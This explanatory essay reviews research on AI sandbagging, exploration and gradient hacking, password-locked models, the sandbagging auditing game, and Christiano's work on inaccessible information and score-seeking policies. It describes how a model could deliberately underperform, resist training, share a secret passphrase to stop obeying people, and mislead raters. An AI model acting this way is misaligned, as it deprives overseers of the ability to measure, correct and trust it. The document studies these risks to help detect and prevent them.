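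If he is right, even a hostile model would have to help its developers in important ways. They could train it to find the security flaws, the tricks for fooling its supervisors, and the manipulative arguments that it might have used against them. They could also ask when it would turn against them. It might answer that it would do so if a certain change to its parameters convinced it that it could safely seize power. Researchers could then make that change in a contained copy and see what happened.

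### Using checked work to check more

People can check the results of some tasks they can't do themselves, and AI help could let them check more. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in programs and checks each flaw by exploiting it. The company can then use the model to examine much larger programs than its engineers could review. This makes it easier to check whether a large program is secure, so the company can train a model to write such programs too. Those programs might support better tools for inspecting AI systems, which would let people check still more tasks.

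Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* later gave a more detailed account of where this could work. He is most optimistic about research that people can judge by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. For conceptual work, such as an overall strategy for making superintelligent AI safe, people often have little to go on except thinking and arguing. He hopes AI systems could first do a huge amount of experimental research, some of it on better ways to judge conceptual research. For example, they might test which forms of AI assistance help people recognise mistakes.

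The process can fail in the same cases as the original hypothesis. If an AI that reviews other AIs' work withholds its most important criticisms, people will accept bad work and may use it to judge the next task. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests planting errors in the work and training the reviewer to point them out. The reviewer then risks being caught if it stays silent about an error it believes no human could have noticed, because a human may have planted it.

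### When no attempt succeeds

The training procedure for the blue banana depended on one success in eight attempts. If all eight fail, every score is 0, the same as the average, so gradient descent has nothing to reinforce.

More attempts help only if success is reasonably likely. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. When p is one in a billion, the chance of a success in 10,000 attempts is about 0.001 per cent.

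An unwilling model could try to keep p that low. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines its title phrase as an AI strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. In the formal definition, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developers want on some of the training tasks, although it has the ability. Producing the behaviour after a slight change to the prompt or a small change to its parameters would be evidence of that ability.

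Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives the example of a model that discovers a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, while reading its code during pretraining. Developers later train the model to break into Linux computers and reward it only when it gets in. If the model wants to save the flaw for later and reliably avoids mentioning it, the training has no effect.

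Holding back can also look like ordinary progress. Jang and colleagues distinguish complete avoidance, where the score never rises, from partial avoidance, where it rises and then levels off too early. The security model could let training raise the number of flaws it reports from two to six and still withhold the other four. Its developers would see a rising curve that flattens, as learning curves usually do.

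To do this, a model has to recognise that it is in training and that its scores will change its future behaviour. It then has to work out which actions to avoid, and avoid them consistently while training changes it. Jang and colleagues built models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning in this way, and found that leading models can reason explicitly about doing so when they have enough information about their training.

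According to Redwood Research, a model can easily resist training when it already knows which action would score well and that action is very different from the ones it takes instead. If the model does not know what will work, it may succeed by accident, and training will reinforce the success. If good and bad actions are similar, a little randomness may produce a good action when the model intended a bad one. Rewarding a mediocre action can also make a similar but better one more likely.

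### Getting a first success

If a model doesn't succeed at a task on its own, developers can add examples of people doing the task to its training, as *When can we trust model evaluations?* suggests. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model produce some successes, which reinforcement learning can then reward. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on a single correct example was highly effective at restoring the performance of a model made to hold back. But reinforcement learning is most useful for tasks that people can check but can't demonstrate, so developers have no examples of people doing them.

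Hubinger's partial answer is to give the model weaker examples that people can produce, then use reinforcement learning to look for stronger ones. To hold back, a model would have to judge which problems people can demonstrate solutions to, since failing on those is pointless. If it can't judge this reliably, it can't tell when failing is safe. For a blue banana, people might demonstrate break-ins on easier computers, then gradually move the model on to the one they can't hack.

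Another approach is to train several different AIs together on the best attempt that any of them makes. If one AI does the task, all of them learn from it. To prevent this, the AIs would have to agree on exactly which methods to avoid. Developers could also suggest a strategy and check that an AI is really trying it, which would make it harder for the AI to avoid every promising approach.

Training on a single success might make the model slightly less inclined to hold back on other tasks, so it would try more methods it had been avoiding. Training would reinforce those too, and the model might soon stop holding back altogether. Redwood Research calls this a cascade. To avoid a cascade, a model would have to stop holding back on some tasks while continuing to hold back on others, and do so again after each change to its parameters. Nobody knows how often cascades happen, and early experiments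 gave some evidence against very rapid ones.

### The risk a model takes by failing

If a model deliberately fails at a task that people know how to do, they can fine-tune it on demonstrations, which may change the motives that made it hold back. The model may therefore do better to cooperate whenever people plausibly know how to do the task, especially if they have other capable AIs to help them.

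Suppose a model hides 50 abilities, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one that people can demonstrate. The chance that they can demonstrate at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If that demonstration starts a cascade, the model may no longer be able to hide any of the 50. A model that hides only one ability faces a 5 per cent risk, which it might accept if the alternative were to have its aims trained away.

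Carlsmith pointed out that even if this reply is right, a model can still hold back on tasks nobody can demonstrate, though doing so may be a mistake. The model's uncertainty about people's abilities then prevents sandbagging more than the training signal does. That uncertainty could also make a model cooperate on some tasks whose results nobody can check. But it makes exceptions harder to predict, since developers would have to know how the model weighs the risks.

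A model may sometimes be able to tell what people can't do. Hubinger imagines developers who train a model to examine its own internal workings for signs of deception. They have examples of deception in other models but none from this one. If the model is deceptive and nobody has caught it, it can infer that people don't know how to find its kind of deception. It can then deliberately fail at the task with little risk that people will demonstrate how to do it.

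### A secret passphrase

For some tasks, none of these methods gives developers a realistic way to get a first success. Suppose copies of a model share a secret passphrase as a signal to stop obeying people and act together. Developers can check a candidate phrase by giving it to a contained copy and seeing whether it does something outrageous. So the model is capable of producing the passphrase, and developers can check its answer.

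If the passphrase is six random words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 30 million years. A phrase with five correct words scores the same as one with none, so training can't approach the answer gradually. Nobody can demonstrate the task, and the model has good reason to be confident of that. Redwood Research is therefore pessimistic about making models reveal signals of this kind.

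One can defend the hypothesis by treating the passphrase as one of its rare exceptions. In most useful work, such as improving a program, there are usually many possible improvements, and other people or AIs may find a flaw independently, whereas a random phrase is known only to those who share it. No one knows whether a real model would have such a phrase. Still, a secret signal could be very useful to AI systems whose developers use them to monitor one another, so this exception might matter a great deal for safety even if it is rare among tasks.

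Adding random noise to a model's internal activity might make it output information it is processing but would otherwise withhold. Redwood Research considers this worth trying because it takes little effort, although initial results were negative.

### Could a model interfere with its own training?

Demonstrations would not be enough if a model could stop them from changing it, a behavior researchers call gradient hacking. In one version Hubinger describes, the model checks whether its goal is intact before attempting a training task, and deliberately fails if the goal has changed. Gradient descent estimates how a small change to each parameter would affect performance if the others stayed fixed. Any change to the goal would make performance worse, so training would tend to leave the goal alone. If this worked, even the weaker hypothesis about tasks people can perform would be in doubt.

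Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult. The model would have to predict how changes to its parameters would affect its own thinking, then arrange its thinking so that training changed it in ways that served its goals. He believes fine-tuning on good examples will probably be a trustworthy test until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own parameters or record commitments in a database, because gradient hacking could be much easier for them.

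*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports this with evidence from attempts to make models resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A method called TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts a model's parameters so that its safety training survives them. But researchers have consistently undone this protection within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A model resisting training can influence only its own internal activity and outputs, whereas the researchers who developed TAR could also choose the data and the training algorithm. If they can't find parameters that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

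The comparison is helpful but limited. Better protection methods may appear. Researchers also usually add the protection after pretraining, but a model's aims might form earlier. Finally, the argument covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers.

A model might limit what it learns in a much cruder way. Redwood Research suggests that while processing each input, it could in effect check whether developers are likely to have demonstrations for it, and hold back if not. Fine-tuning would then teach it which tasks to do well, without making it try harder on the rest.

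### A thousand abilities to test

This possibility is especially troublesome for developers with many abilities to examine, since they can't afford extensive training on each one. Training on a few tasks would be enough if the model made one general decision about whether to hold back, because the training could reverse that decision for every task. If the model decides separately for each kind of task, training may change its decisions only for the kinds it includes.

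There are reasons to hope that the effect would extend beyond the training tasks. To hold back only outside training, the model would have to recognise training tasks reliably, with no memory of earlier examples except what its parameters contain. But human demonstrations can be easy for a model to recognise, particularly if they are much worse than its own work or written in a different style.

Small budgets also cause failures unrelated to sandbagging. Suppose developers make 1,000 small-budget attempts to bring out abilities that a perfectly cooperative model has, and 2 per cent fail because of poor prompts or bad data. They will see 20 apparent exceptions to the hypothesis. If a model were deliberately hiding one or two abilities, those failures would be difficult to find among the accidental ones. Retrying each failed attempt with a larger budget would remove many of the accidental failures.

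### The argument that elicitation bounds risk

To rule out a dangerous ability, developers need to show that the model would not perform much better in deployment than it did under elicitation, which takes more than an elicitation method that usually works. Redwood Research breaks the argument for this into separate claims, and developers have two main ways to make it.

One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. The argument begins with the claim that the developers have listed every plausible reason the model might underperform, but they could have missed one. For example, a model asked to fool a detector of harmful behaviour might write what a human would write in reply, instead of working out how best to fool the detector.

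The next step in the argument is that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This is plausible for an aversion to harmful tasks. Such an aversion should show up in many situations, so including a few dangerous tasks in training could remove it. The claim is much less plausible for a model that holds back only on a few tasks of great strategic importance, because general training may never include them.

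To complete the argument, developers have to claim that any remaining causes of underperformance are unlikely. They might point out that the model can't think of ways to sandbag. A Redwood Research author considered this fairly good evidence in January 2025, but it is weaker now that leading models can reason about sandbagging. Developers could also look for suspicious results. If successively larger models get steadily better at a task and the latest is suddenly worse, it may be sandbagging. So may a model that solves hard problems but fails at easier ones.

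These signs make sandbagging difficult. If a model holds back on a few tasks, its failures there may stand out, but holding back on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the habit. If a model did poor work on all research, developers would put a large engineering effort into improving it. Sandbagging is easier on unfamiliar abilities. For example, nobody knows how well to expect a model to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector, so a low score would raise little suspicion.

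The other way to make the argument is to fine-tune the model for the specific dangerous ability, training it on some tasks and testing it on others. Developers must then claim that if the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to training and five to the test. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AIs, there is a 50 per cent chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training would never penalise the model for holding back.

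Long answers may let a model distinguish training from the test. When it trains on human demonstrations, it learns to continue text that a person wrote, but in the test it continues its own text. If it can detect the difference, it could imitate people faithfully in training and still hold back in the test. Developers could make this harder by inserting human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular intervals.

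Developers also have to claim that the training signal penalises underperformance. This is false if human graders can't tell the model's best work from slightly worse work, or if human demonstrations are below the model's real level. It can also be false if the methods that work best for people differ from those that work best for AIs. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so training them to imitate the humans might have made them worse.

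A checkable result helps most with the claim that success scores better than failure, because a grader can easily tell an image of a blue banana from a blank screen. It does not show that the training tasks include the ones on which the model would hold back, or guarantee that penalising underperformance in training removes it.

That final claim can fail if the model never takes the successful action, or if it interferes with its own training. It can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Demonstrations are expensive, and developers may not have enough of them. Sandbagging may also be too rare to affect the average score much. A model that deliberately fails one training task in 1,000 lowers its score by only 0.1 percentage points, so training puts little pressure on it to stop, yet that task could be the only one that matters for safety. The Redwood Research author worries more about ordinary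 failures like these than about gradient hacking.

Demonstrations also limit what developers can learn from a successful result, which shows that the model can reach the demonstrated level but leaves its maximum unknown. If developers fine-tune a model on a grandmaster's chess moves and it matches the grandmaster, it might have been able to play much better before the fine-tuning. If it still plays worse than the grandmaster, it was probably below that level all along, unless it needed a different way of thinking to play well.

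### Hiding an ability or never learning it

A model that performs badly may be hiding an ability it already has, or it may be avoiding learning one. Redwood Research treats both as sandbagging. In the second case, the model performs below its potential, but it has no hidden ability to use against anyone.

Suppose developers want to train a model to design better experiments, and it does not yet know which of ten approaches works best. It could choose one arbitrarily and use it every time. Training would then never compare that approach with the other nine, so neither the developers nor the model would find out which was best. If the model chose a poor approach, the developers would not get better experiments, but the model couldn't design them for its own purposes either. Its own-use capability on this task would be no greater than its aligned capability.

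This kind of failure could still do harm, because developers may need AI systems to learn specialised skills for safety research or to produce good training data for other models. Tests for dangerous abilities are more vulnerable to a model hiding its abilities, because they are meant to find out what the model can already do. Using one copy of a model to monitor another has the same weakness, since a copy that can devise a subtle attack may also be able to recognise one and not report it.

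Redwood Research is much less worried about models that avoid learning. A model that knows about a flaw in Linux can choose never to use it, but a model that doesn't know which methods will succeed can't be sure of avoiding them. It may stumble on a good one, which training will then reinforce. The model can make this less likely by always using the same approach, but developers can train several models that start with different approaches. The distinction also applies only while the model remains ignorant. If it later had time to practise where nobody could train it, it might learn the skill for its own purposes.

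The difference also complicates tests for dangerous abilities. When a model displays the blue banana after a long training run, its developers know that it can hack the computer now, but they may not know whether it could before the training.

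## How well has training recovered abilities that models were made to hide?

To tell whether training has brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one, researchers can take a model that is good at a task and train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure how well the model can really do. Then they leave the password out, try to improve the model's performance with further training, and compare the result with the score it got with the password.

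*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. For each problem, one training example paired the problem with a poor answer from a much weaker model, and another put the password before and after the problem and paired it with a good answer. The password was an ordinary sentence asking the model to read the problem carefully. The trained model imitated the weaker one by default and used its full ability when it saw the password.

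They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so a request to translate like a professional would qualify, but one that included a French–English dictionary would not. The password qualifies because it contains no help with the problems. In tests on mathematics, only text very close to the real password raised the score. Worked examples in the prompt and two common tricks for getting round a model's restrictions did not.

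### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned them on a few good answers from other sources, such as GPT-4, repeating each answer many times.

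For the three tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. A likely reason is that a full solution to a programming problem contains far more information than one letter out of four, and is harder for the model to memorise.

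The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B, probably through weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one without copying all its mistakes. But they often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many examples they saw. A model's score after such training can therefore be well below its real limit. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the results were weaker evidence of what Claude 3 could do.

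A model can also fail to recover a hidden ability because good demonstrations are hard for it to imitate. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, locked models trained on reference explanations never performed as well as they did with the password. They came very close when trained on demonstrations from the strong model they had learned from.

Demonstrations in one area also helped in others. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, even in models that had a different password for each branch. Training on code also helped with mathematics. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, reported that models scored about 28 per cent in mathematics after training on code and 30 per cent after training on mathematics. He warned that this transfer depends on the model being unable to guess which areas developers will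 train on.

### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also studied the case where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. One method they used was expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password. A checker marked each attempt right or wrong, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64, breaking ties at random.

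Suppose the model starts by solving 5 per cent of the problems. About 32 of its 640 attempts succeed, so half of the 64 training examples are correct. The next round will probably contain more successes. As with the blue banana, the method fails if no attempt succeeds.

The results were consistent with this. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code, as long as the weak model that the locked one imitated was reasonably competent. It worked less well for mathematics when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which is very bad at such problems. Training failed when the locked model produced random text by default. A few mediocre solutions could help a lot, though. After fine-tuning on 16 solutions from a somewhat better model, a locked model often reached a high score in fewer steps of reinforcement learning. This supports Hubinger's suggestion that developers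 start with weaker examples that people can produce.

In April 2026, Jang and colleagues found that supervised training on correct examples quickly restored the hidden ability, even in test models that had resisted reinforcement learning. This kind of training doesn't depend on what the model tries.

### The auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that their models were hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, worked with FAR.AI and Anthropic on a more realistic exercise, published in December 2025 as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team built five models, and a blue team tried to work out which were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had built them.

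Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of the models in the 2024 study. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a hacking exercise. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. One occasionally switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to imitate a smaller model. One question listed some furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one and answered 8. The smaller model made a similar mistake and answered 6.

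In the first phase, the blue team could not train the models. It spent 160 person-hours reading their answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned repeatedly on one successful solution from a Claude model. It hoped that using a single example would recover a sandbagging model's hidden abilities without improving a harmless model much.

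Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and the blue team's confidence that the model was sandbagging went from 25 to 96 per cent. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercise. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

| Training | Cedar: held back on many tasks | Oak: held back only on hacking | Harmless models |
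|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery, found after the game | Some improved |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain on hacking | Some improved |
| Training to stop refusing requests | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Training Cedar on a demonstration from a set of hard science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training Oak on a demonstration of a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but did not change its hacking score. The blue team took the lack of improvement in similar tests as a sign that Oak was harmless, so training on the wrong tasks made the team's judgement of Oak worse.

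The models in which Greenblatt and colleagues found transfer had hidden abilities in every area they were trained on, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with theirs. In a commentary on the auditing game, Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom explain that training a model on one task where it was sandbagging often removed sandbagging on others, while training on tasks where it was already doing its best generally did not. Developers who rely on transfer therefore have to include at least one task on which the model is holding back, and they don't know which tasks those are.

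Training against refusals was even less effective. Models trained to give helpful answers to harmful requests almost stopped refusing, but their scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had restored hidden abilities this way, often with training examples much more like the test.

### Why recovery was easier than detection

Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it missed Oak and still suspected the other two harmless models. This was partly because harmless models improved too. One of them gained 10 points on the science questions after a single demonstration. So did the small reference model on a reasoning task, and the blue team knew that model was harmless.

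Tic-tac-toe was an extreme case. Most models went from their usual score to nearly 100 per cent after one demonstration. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The models learned this from the demonstration, so their higher scores don't show whether they had been hiding any skill at the game.

Training can also add to an ability that a model really is hiding. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercise by about 35 points, while giving it the password raised the score by only 13. A tester who treated the whole gain from training as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability by about 22 points.

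The blue team also became suspicious of Yew, one of the harmless models, because they expected better performance from a model of its size. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, and performed like it, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train every model on a demonstration of each test and use the higher scores, without deciding which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends this for the short term. Outside testers may not be able to do it, because companies don't always let them train the models. A company also has reason to care whether a low score was deliberate. The institute notes in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which better test scores would not remove.

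### When good answers are scarce

Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations was still the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities in November 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). This method is hard to apply to open-ended work such as research, where people may be unable to write a correct demonstration and can only partly judge the AI's answers. There is much less evidence about these tasks than about exam questions and code.

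The available evidence gives reason for caution. Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, found that a model asked for ideas for machine-learning experiments can keep undermining the work even after being trained against a weaker model's scores. Another option is to train on easy cases with reliable answers and hope the improvement carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines this approach, but for models that are not sandbagging. A model as selective as Oak might do its best on every easy case and hold back only on the hard ones.

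Researchers can also try to change a model's internal activity directly, which doesn't require correct answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared these lists when a model was answering honestly and when it was holding back. The average difference between them gives a direction, v, which the researchers scaled to length 1. They then replaced h with

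h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where t\* is the model's usual position along v when it answers honestly. This moves the model to its honest position in that one direction and leaves everything else about h unchanged.

Making this change in a few selected layers of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of their hidden performance on multiple-choice questions and matched fine-tuning on every model. But the researchers found the honest position by running each model with its password. Developers who suspect a real model of sandbagging have no password, so they would need some other way to see its best performance. Le and colleagues list a few honest examples as one possible way to find the honest position.

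### How closely does a locked model resemble a real one?

Researchers study password-locked models as stand-ins for a future model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. That model could differ from password-locked ones in ways that make it harder to unlock.

The most important difference may be that a password-locked model has seen examples of good answers in training, always next to the password. A model with a new way of breaking into computers would have worked it out for itself, and no example of it might exist anywhere. Fine-tuning may recover behaviour that a model has practised more easily than behaviour it would have to reason its way to. Roger suggested a test of this in his talk. A model that is good at mathematics and Welsh can probably do mathematics in Welsh, even if it has rarely seen any. Researchers could train it to do badly only at mathematics in Welsh, then see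 whether they could recover an ability that nobody had directly taught it. As of January 2025, he and his colleagues had not run the experiment.

Password-locking also usually involves a small amount of training added to a model that already does the task well, so it might be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover as models that acquired it later, but they still needed few.

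A real sandbagger might also influence how its training generalises. A password-locked model that learned from code also improved at mathematics, but it wasn't trying to prevent that improvement. In a post accompanying the 2024 paper, Roger and Greenblatt thought that a scheming model might try to, so their reinforcement learning results could be considerably too optimistic. They proposed letting a red team retrain the model at intervals during the recovery attempt, so that the red team would decide how the model generalised at each stage.

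Other differences, though, might make a real schemer easier to unlock or detect. More capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so a capable schemer might be quicker to unlock than a 7-billion-parameter test model. Taylor and Bloom note that a locked model doesn't have to think about when or how to underperform, because its training has already settled this. A real schemer would probably have to reason about it during the task, and people might be able to read that reasoning. In a practice round before the auditing game, a model that had learned to sandbag from explicit instructions made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it easily.

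How a model came to hold back can also affect whether a correction works. Le and colleagues found that the internal direction for underperformance differed depending on whether it came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A correction they derived from prompted models did not work on fine-tuned ones. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that suitable cues in a prompt about the consequences of a test can make some models underperform without any special training.

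Researchers have few examples of natural sandbagging to check their artificial models against. In *White Box Control at UK AISI* (2025), the institute's researchers searched the records of their past tests, across many models and tasks, and found no overt signs of sandbagging. Some models had, however, recognised that they were being tested or had quietly avoided a request.

Failures to recover hidden abilities from artificial models are therefore stronger evidence than successes. Oak shows that a model can hide an ability that training on other tasks doesn't bring out, however artificial Oak is. A single successful demonstration shows only that the method works on models of that kind. Roger and Greenblatt considered their results a moderate reason to doubt that scheming models could sandbag effectively on similar tasks. They also thought the results supported the "no sandbagging on checkable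 tasks" hypothesis in many practical cases, though probably not in general, since reinforcement learning had failed when initial performance was very weak. In 2025, Redwood Research was still highly uncertain about how hard sandbagging is to prevent, and expected the answer to depend partly on the field.

Even if training works just as well on a real model, developers will find that harder to confirm, because they won't have a password that lets them measure the model's true score.

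## What happens when developers cannot check the answer?

Training recovered hidden abilities from password-locked models because researchers had correct answers, or could at least tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers often lack both the answers and a way to check the model's. The company with the security model can test each flaw the model reports, but it may have no reliable way to tell whether an intruder is already in its network. Even if the model can detect one, the company has no correct answers to train it on.

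Christiano (2020) calls facts like this "inaccessible information." His main example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model might build a detailed picture of her thoughts and still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Developers could learn about her thoughts only indirectly, for instance by asking the model what she would say in various situations.

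### Checking and transfer

One way developers can learn a fact is to check it themselves, using other accessible facts if necessary. For example, they can find out what Alice will do by waiting. They can also use randomised experiments to test, though not with certainty, what she would do under conditions they can create. Some facts are harder to check than others, but Christiano simplifies by asking whether anyone can test the fact even once during training.

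The other way is transfer, where developers train a model to provide one fact and the simplest model that does so also provides another. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month correctly. If it had learned a fully accurate physical simulation, developers could run the simulation for longer.

Accessible information is the smallest set that is closed under checking and transfer. To build the set, start with what people can check unaided. Add whatever they can check with the help of those facts and whatever a model provides by transfer, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. All other information is inaccessible. Christiano's examples come in pairs:

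| Accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| Am I coughing? | What is happening in my immune system? |
| How will senators vote? | What alliances and agreements exist in the senate? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |
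| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |

The last pair depends on transfer, and Christiano says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

A commenter asked why transfer should count at all, since the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might give false answers to the rest. Christiano replied that transfer makes a fact accessible only if the model reports that fact correctly. If the model says that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, it has not made Neptune's weight accessible. In a more formal version, each question f has a code R(f), and the test uses the simplest function that maps the code of every accessible question to its true answer. A new question is accessible by transfer if it has some code that this function also maps to its true answer.

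The commenter still objected that people who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer have no reason to trust the answer, even when it is right. So a fact can meet Christiano's definition but be of little use to developers.

### Where inaccessible information comes from

Models build up inaccessible information because it helps them predict accessible information. Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Its researchers train a model on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and the model then predicts their positions accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that it has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics. But the researchers can't read the laws off its parameters. They also can't reward it for stating the laws correctly, because they don't know the laws.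 They could reward short, plausible descriptions, but many of those are false.

One reader doubted Flint's presumption because people in ancient times could predict the positions of the stars without a law of gravity. The model might have found a similar method. It would then have no such law to report, and its failure to state one would not mean it was hiding anything from its developers.

Scientific theories are a relatively easy case because they are usually simple. Christiano worries more about knowledge that resembles human intuition. A person may be confident that one tower of cards is steadier than another, or that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but have no justification except a good record of similar judgements. Developers who rely on a model's record in the same way may end up with a model that they don't understand or that behaves badly in new situations.

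### Three policies

A policy is a rule for turning an input, such as a question, into an output. Christiano compares three policies, including M and M\*. M reports only accessible facts, so it predicts what Alice will say but can't explain whether she is happy. M\* uses everything M has inferred about Alice and also puts it into words, which is what developers want. M\* must be at least somewhat more complex than M. Otherwise, training a model only to predict Alice's words would have produced M\*, and her thoughts would be accessible by transfer.

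Developers can easily tell M and M\* apart. M neither describes Alice's thoughts nor makes up a believable story about them, because either would take extra machinery. Developers can therefore train the model to answer checkable questions correctly and to give plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M does badly at this, so training moves the model away from it.

Training uses a loss function, L(x, y), which assigns a penalty to answer y on question x. The third policy does well in training because it answers each x with whichever y has the lowest penalty. Christiano calls it BAD, or the instrumental policy, and it can also be described as a score-seeking policy. Asked whether Alice is happy, it gives the answer it predicts the questioner will find most believable. It needs no new knowledge to do this, because developers have to compute the penalty to train on it. The penalty is therefore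 accessible information, which M is already good at predicting.

Suppose the trainers penalise wrong answers to questions they can check and implausible answers to questions they can't:

| Question | M | M\* | Score-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | Correct, no penalty | Correct, no penalty | Correct, no penalty |
| Is Alice happy? She is, and the trainers think so. | No useful answer, penalty | "Yes", no penalty | "Yes", no penalty |
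| Is Alice happy? She is not, but the trainers think she is. | No useful answer, penalty | "No", penalty | "Yes", no penalty |

If the trainers are never wrong, M\* and the score-seeking policy get the same score, so the scores don't favour either one. When the trainers are wrong, as in the last row, they penalise the honest answer and the score-seeking policy scores higher. Training on human ratings has already taught some language models to mislead the people who rate them.

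A weak model might be bad at score-seeking because it doesn't understand its trainers well enough. Christiano expects this protection to disappear by the time models reach human level. A score-seeking policy can use the same knowledge as M\* and report the truth whenever that scores best.

Asking the model whether it is being honest doesn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation with a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks the model if it is now completely honest, it says yes.

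### Why score-seeking may be simpler to learn

When policies tie, the biases of the training method decide between them. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* treats machine learning roughly as a search for the most probable model given the training data. By Bayes' rule,

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model).

If the training answers are good enough, an honest model and a model that predicts human answers can both fit them perfectly. P(data | model) is then the same for both, so the choice between them depends on P(model), the prior probability that the training method effectively assigns to each.

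In 2021, Christiano gave illustrative numbers for this. Both models need the same picture of the world, which might take a trillion bits to specify. The honest model also has to translate between that picture and ordinary language, which might take another 10,000 bits. Predicting human answers, a simple form of score-seeking, might take only 1,000 more, because the picture of the world already includes people who know what words mean, and the model only has to find the part that predicts what they would write.

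If every extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the model that predicts human answers starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than the honest one, even though the honest translation adds only one hundred-millionth to the total length. Real training doesn't follow this exact rule, so developers can't use the calculation to predict which model they will get. But it shows how a general preference for simple models could favor a model that predicts human answers over an honest one.

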